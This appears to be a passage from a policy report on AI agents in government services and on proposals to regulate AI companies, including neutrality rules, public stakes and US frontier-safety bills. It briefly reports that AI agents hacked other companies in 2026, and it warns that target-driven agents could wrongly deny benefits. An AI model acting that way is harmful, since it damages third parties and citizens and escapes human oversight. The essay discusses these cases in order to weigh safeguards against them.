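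Six interviews are a small sample, and the researchers recruited everyone through a course on AI in government that one of them coordinated, so the agencies may be more interested in AI than most. The findings are still plausible because they fit what is generally known about large bureaucracies. Schmitz and colleagues admit that they treat each public body in isolation and do not examine the companies that supply its agents or help to audit them, which is the study's most important gap on corporate influence.

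In *The Agentic State*, Ilves and colleagues argue for handing more work to AI agents, and faster. They want agents to make routine decisions according to performance targets and pass only unusual cases to people. They argue that today's services already fail many citizens. A standard online service for new parents might register a birth and start a benefit claim, but it would do little for a single mother who isn't a citizen, has given birth outside her home district and may lose her housing. Designing a service for every such situation is too expensive, since even Estonia has spent millions of euros on redesigning services for a few major life events, but an agent could put together the right help for each person.

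This is a serious argument, because slow and confusing services also do harm, and people who never receive a benefit rarely appear in a scandal. But the agents are supposed to pass unusual cases like the mother's to an official, so agencies would still need enough skilled staff to help her. Performance targets are another risk. Robodebt was expected to save more than A$1 billion, and a system that pursues such a target with no official to stop it could repeat the mistake. The white paper's first version leaves out AI safety, ethics and regulation, so it does not explain how an agency would notice such a mistake.

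The two positions overlap, because Schmitz and colleagues also want to reduce one-off approvals and involve frontline staff. An agency could let agents approve claims by themselves but require a person to confirm every refusal or demand for repayment. Mistaken approvals would cost public money, but an official who could see the evidence would at least have a chance to catch mistakes like those that ruined people in Australia and the Netherlands.

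### Whether the rules reach the supplier

A supplier can change how a service works without breaking any rule. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 benefit claims a year and sends 10 percent of them to an official because it is unsure. The supplier then releases an update that makes the agent more confident, and the share falls to 4 percent:

100,000 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 6,000

The agent now decides 6,000 claims a year that a person would have decided. The legislature has not changed the law, and the agency may not know about the shift.

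M-25-21 would require the agency to monitor the system, so its staff might notice the drop. But the memorandum binds only the agency, which has to control the supplier through the contract. Canada's directive goes a little further. It requires departments to secure the right to access and test a supplier's software, including each version it releases. An auditor could then find the cause of the change, if the department's contract included this right and the department had someone who could run the test.

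Of the four, only the AI Act is written throughout to regulate suppliers. A company that sells a high-risk system must document it, manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. If the company builds the system on somebody else's AI model, it and the model's developer must agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will provide. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on such cooperation is the same as for breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

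However, a developer can avoid some of these duties. If an agency uses a general chatbot to assess benefit claims, the law treats the agency as the provider of a new high-risk system. The chatbot's developer would normally have to provide documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give the agency access for testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly prohibited customers from turning its product into a high-risk system. The developer could still charge the agency, which would be responsible for a system it can't fully examine.

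The rights assessment depends on suppliers too. The agency must consider what the supplier tells it about risks, and in similar cases it may rely on an assessment the supplier has already done. The agency must also update the assessment if it thinks something has changed, but it can only do this if it knows about the change.

Supervision also depends on who built the system. If OpenAI sold an agency a complete benefits system based on its own model, the EU's AI Office would supervise OpenAI and the national authority would supervise the agency. If a local contractor built the same system on OpenAI's model, the national authority would supervise both the contractor and the agency. This division puts the largest companies under a regulator with EU-wide powers, but neither regulator would automatically see the whole service.

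Article 22 can apply to a private company under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case. If a supplier's score effectively decides a claim, the supplier may legally be the decision-maker, and the citizen may have rights against it directly. The EU's highest court added in a 2025 case that people can ask for an understandable explanation of how the system used their data. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. These rights help people only one at a time and after a decision has gone against them.

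None of the four rules deals with a supplier's financial interest in the result. An agency could test its system, publish an assessment and offer appeals, and still reward the supplier for every claim it refuses, much as the US Medicare pilot does. Appeals would correct some wrong refusals, but the supplier could keep its reward for the rest.

To keep control of how the service works, the agency would have to set the threshold for human review itself, keep its own log of every decision, and test each update on old cases before it goes live. If an update cut referrals from 10 to 4 percent, the agency would see 80 of 2,000 past claims sent to an official instead of 200. The test doesn't require access to the supplier's model, so even a city with little bargaining power could run it, as long as the supplier couldn't switch the service to the new version first.

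## Proposals to regulate AI companies or share their ownership

Purchasing rules and public AI services help a city deal with AI companies as they are. Legislators could also change the companies by separating their businesses, taking shares in them, limiting their political spending or supervising what they build. Most current proposals are American, as are most of the leading developers.

### Separating businesses and serving customers equally

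*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that ordinary competition cases come too late for AI. A competition authority usually acts after a company has begun to abuse its position, and it needs a separate case for each offender. Judges with little technical expertise then decide the outcome, perhaps years after customers became locked in. A company harmed by the abuse could sue, but it may rent its model or computing power from the company it would be suing.

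Narechania and Sitaraman would rather set rules in advance, as US law has long done for utilities. Structural separation would stop a company from owning businesses at several layers of the AI stack. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests, for example, barring cloud companies from selling AI models, or chip designers from investing in AI developers. A neutrality rule would be milder, letting a company keep its businesses but requiring it to treat outside customers as well as it treats its own products. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* proposes both for the cloud, partly because government agencies, including the Defense Department, depend on it.

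These rules target the fourth premise of the argument for corporate dominance, that companies turn their gains into more resources. Under them, a company that dominated one layer could not use that position to take over the next. Separation would also weaken the first premise, that companies can deploy better agents, because a developer like Google DeepMind could no longer rely on its parent company's chips.

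*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes forbidding model developers to discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed or quality. The rule would cover the developer's own products and any company in which it has a material interest. Developers could still refuse service to criminals or slow down spammers. The best-known example used to support neutrality is Windsurf, a startup whose AI agent wrote software using Anthropic's Claude. After reports in 2025 that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off its access to Claude. Anthropic's executives said they did not want to help their main competitor, but Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic also sold a rival product, Claude Code.

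This could matter to a city that never deals with a model developer directly. In the earlier example, a rival offered permit software for $1 million a year and moving cost the equivalent of $200,000 a year, so the present supplier could charge up to $1.2 million. Suppose $300,000 of the rival's price pays for a rented model, and the model's developer owns part of the present supplier. If the developer doubles what it charges the rival, and the rival passes this on, the limit rises:

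$1 million + $0.3 million + $0.2 million = $1.5 million

A neutrality rule would prohibit the increase. It would be harder to enforce against a developer that quietly slowed the rival's service, because the rival might not be able to tell whether the slowdown was deliberate or caused by a busy data centre. The rule also would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, since a developer that forbids a use to every customer treats them all alike.

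Industry's main objection is that the market already works. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, calls every layer of AI production intensely competitive. The ranking of model developers has changed fast. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate that OpenAI received half of what businesses spent on access to models at the end of 2023 but 27 percent in 2025, when Anthropic received 40 percent and Google 21 percent. They reply that this may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its customers for a few months before the next one takes over. That is possible, but one would not expect a monopolist to offer the deep discounts of 2026, unless they are temporary.

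Opponents also say that regulation discourages innovation, and the US Supreme Court has warned that making companies share their facilities could reduce their incentive to invest. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that similar rules for internet providers helped online businesses flourish, and that without such rules, investors may avoid funding startups that a dominant platform could put out of business. Narechania and Sitaraman also doubt that open models remove the need for regulation, because these models still run on a few companies' chips and clouds. They predicted in 2024 that open models might quickly fall behind, but that prediction looks weaker now that the average gap is about four months. A city that can run an open model on its own machines has less need for neutrality rules than Windsurf did.

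The broadest plan in Congress would license AI companies and limit which businesses they can combine. In October 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, published a framework for a National AI Charter Act. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their right to operate, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Each charter would last ten years. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and it could not run a search engine, a social network or a bank. Jayapal confirmed that Amazon would have to choose between its cloud business and its AI systems (Saxena, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, 2026).

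Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the plan and compares it to the public terms that banks and drug makers must meet. But an agency, not Congress, charters national banks. If Congress had to vote on each large AI company, those companies would have a strong reason to spend money to influence legislators, which could increase the influence that Jayapal wants to reduce.

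*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) defends the plan's breadth by arguing that lobbyists can easily stall single-issue bills one at a time. But a broad bill gives every affected company a reason to fight it. The framework is not yet a bill, and it does not define "AI company".

### Public ownership stakes

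The US government already takes shares in technology companies. It owns part of Intel, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies $2.013 billion in grants for quantum computing in exchange for shares. In June President Trump confirmed that he was considering something similar for AI. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's Sam Altman for more than a year.

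There are several versions:

- OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households.
- In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of its shares, as part of a plan in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and others would do the same.
- Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

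A stake addresses the fourth premise by giving the public part of what companies gain, but how much difference it makes depends on its size. In September the Campaign Legal Center put OpenAI's value at close to $1 trillion, so 5 percent would be worth about $50 billion. A fund that spent 4 percent of that each year would have $2 billion to spend, or about $6 per American. The same money could do more as a budget for public computing, but it would equal only 4 percent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The stake Sanders proposed would provide ten times as much.

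The trouble is that the government would also be OpenAI's customer and regulator. As a customer, it should bargain for the lowest price, but as a shareholder it loses when the company earns less. Suppose it could negotiate a permanent discount of $100 million a year from an AI company that investors value at 20 times its yearly profit. The company's value would fall by $2 billion, and the government's shares would lose 5 or 50 percent of that:

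$2 billion × 0.05 = $100 million

$2 billion × 0.50 = $1 billion

The discount makes up for the loss within a year with the small stake, but takes ten years with the large one, longer than most officials stay in their jobs. The government would still gain in the end, but the loss would appear in the fund's accounts immediately.

The regulator's conflict of interest could involve much larger sums. If blocking an unsafe model cut the value of a $1 trillion company by a tenth, a 5 percent stake would lose $5 billion and a 50 percent stake $50 billion. If the fund paid dividends to households, voters might also object to blocking the model. Owning shares in all the leading companies would reduce the government's temptation to favour one of them, but it would also give the government a financial reason to protect them all from newcomers, including open models that cities could use for almost nothing.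 The neutrality and separation rules would probably lower the value of those shares too.

Big Technology's *The United States’ OpenAI Equity Stake, Meta The Neocloud, Karp’s Attack* therefore calls the 5 percent plan "absurd" and favors taxing the companies instead. A tax also gives the government some interest in their profits, but that interest doesn't depend on which company earns them. Adam Thierer, who opposes even partial public ownership, also accepts broad-based taxes.

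In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) warns that companies could use shares to buy "political indulgence" from a government that then hesitates to investigate them. To prevent this, Kalash proposes that a separate public fund hold the shares, rather than a ministry that buys or regulates AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial task. Companies would get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law, no preference in public purchasing and no promise of a bailout.

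These barriers would stop a minister from voting the shares to change what a chatbot says, but they would do less to prevent informal pressure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive that month, 11 days after he resigned, following direct lobbying by Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump didn't need a vote on the board to influence it. The barriers also leave the government's financial interest in place, and a president who controlled both the fund and the regulators could ignore the separation between them. Kalash's plan is safest in a country whose regulators are already independent, and with a stake small enough that losing money on it would not matter much.

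Some of Kalash's conditions would help public bodies more than owning shares would. In return for subsidies or public computing, a company could promise to keep critical public services running if it failed, and could leave essential parts of its system with a third party. If the company went bankrupt, these protections would be more useful than dividends to a city that relied on it.

B Cavello of the Aspen Institute told Mother Jones that relying on ownership stakes amounts to "accepting defeat on other forms of regulation". Cavello would instead reserve 20 percent of each data centre for publicly accessible and accountable uses. If that applied to everything the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025, it would reserve about 14 percent of the world's AI compute. The companies would surely oppose it, but it would directly address the shortage of public computing.

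### Disclosure and limits on political influence

The fourth premise also assumes that companies can use money to get more favorable rules. The Campaign Legal Center proposes that voters be able to trace election spending to its original donors, and that regulators make sure groups claiming to be independent of a candidate really are. Its most ambitious aim is to end the unlimited election spending that the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed in 2010.

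That decision treats independent political spending as protected speech, so Congress can't ban it unless the court reverses itself or the constitution is amended. This reform is therefore unlikely within a few years. The Campaign Legal Center argues that unlimited spending undermines free speech, because a few donors drown out everyone else.

Disclosure is easier but would change less. The public already knew the main donors to both AI networks in the 2026 elections, and many voters held the money against the candidates who received it. Better disclosure rules would help most with nonprofits that hide their donors and with advertisements that never mention AI.

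None of these reforms would apply to companies that help write the law. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the journalist Rebecca Kern says Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape AI bills that passed in New York and Illinois. She expects less industry resistance to a federal law on the same model, an approach OpenAI's head of global affairs calls "reverse federalism". The resulting laws are not obviously weak, since Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, from 2028. But voters can't judge the companies' influence unless they know what wording each company requested. Legislatures could publish those requests without restricting anyone's speech.

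No leading proposal directly addresses AI agents that contact officials. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September 2026, would ask the US standards agency for guidelines on tracking agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Its sponsors were concerned about cyberattacks, not lobbying. A Senate bill listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) would require callers and texters to disclose when AI is imitating a human. It might cover an agent that calls a legislator's office, but apparently not one that submits comments on a proposed rule through a website.

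A rule for this purpose would have to avoid penalising people who use AI because they struggle with English or can't afford a lawyer. Officials might take their comments less seriously if they saw only a label reading "written by AI". Requiring an agent to state whom it represents and who is paying for it would be better. The signed credentials that Ilves and colleagues propose for agents could carry this information, so an agency could see that one company had sent 5,000 differently worded comments. A company willing to lie could still pose as 5,000 citizens, so the agency would need to check a sample.

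### Direct oversight of frontier developers

Three proposals in Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have the most advanced models tested, and let the government block dangerous ones. They respond to fears about safety, particularly after AI agents hacked other companies in 2026. Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote one of them, argues in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that voluntary promises can't last because a more careful company risks falling behind its competitors.

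| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
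| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the main source for this comparison. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models become more capable and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

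These proposals mainly address the fifth premise, that governments' authority does not make up for companies' advantages. The SAFE AI Act would also affect the first premise, because evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. The government would know how far the best private models were ahead of those on sale, which outsiders can now only guess. But like the EU's AI Act, these proposals would not improve a city's agent or lower the price of its permit software.

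Critics such as Ball expect companies to capture a central regulator because the companies understand the technology better. Putting government evaluators inside the companies would partly address this, since the evaluators could examine the systems directly instead of relying on a company's description. But the evaluators might come to share the companies' views, or leave to work for them at a much higher salary. Independent testers can also lose their impartiality if they depend on developers for business.

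Another objection is that officials could block models because they dislike the companies that make them. A court in California found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for that kind of reason. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and says the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". How well this protects companies would depend on how quickly a court could review an order, since a developer whose model was off the market for six months might never win back its customers.

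All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. This is a change from the summer, when the original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have moved the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte has not signed on to the revised version. Leading the Future had campaigned for a single national rulebook, so the new bills suggest that its spending has not produced the law it wanted.

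None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. Lau and colleagues report that from January Democrats will hold 56 of the Senate's 100 seats and at least 259 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to advance a bill in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 House members, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Trump prefers voluntary commitments, such as the accord he signed with the heads of the leading companies in September. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) finds no consensus on what a final law should contain, although some Republicans have joined efforts to slow AI development and 64 percent of Americans think it has been moving too fast.

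### Speed, new laws and state power

| Proposal | Does it need a new law? | Likely speed | Power it would give the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality rules | Yes, to apply across the industry | Soon after the law takes effect | Modest: settling disputes over price and service |
| Structural separation | Yes, though a court can order it in a single case | Years | Large, but mostly used once |
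| Small non-voting stake | Not always, since companies can offer shares | Months | Small if the barriers hold |
| 50 percent stake | Yes | Years | Very large |
| Donor disclosure | Mostly | By the next election | Small |
| MONITOR or SAFE AI Act | Yes | Emergency powers first under SAFE, most other measures after 18 months | Large: deciding which models companies may release |

Government ownership of a small stake could be the first of these proposals to take effect, but it would reduce agencies' dependence on suppliers the least. An agency that can't leave its supplier would still be unable to leave if the government owned 5 percent of the company. Neutrality rules look more useful because they would keep rival suppliers in business without letting officials choose which models people may use. They would need an act of Congress, though, and they have no prominent sponsor there except as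 part of the much broader charter plan.

The SAFE AI Act's delayed start is a serious weakness. If Congress passed it in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, just after OpenAI's present agreement with federal agencies ends. By then, agencies will have had over two more years to build their work around particular models. States could act sooner, and Lau and colleagues expect them to after Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. A state could set purchasing terms for all its cities or publish what companies ask for in its AI bills, but it could not easily break up Amazon.

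People who fear state power have most reason to worry about the charter, the 50 percent stake and the MONITOR Act's licences, because each could make a company's survival or its next product depend on the goodwill of politicians. But rejecting a licensing law would not keep the government out of these decisions. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles new models. A model's release may now depend on a private conversation with the White House, so a statute with published standards and a right of appeal could give developers more protection than they currently have.
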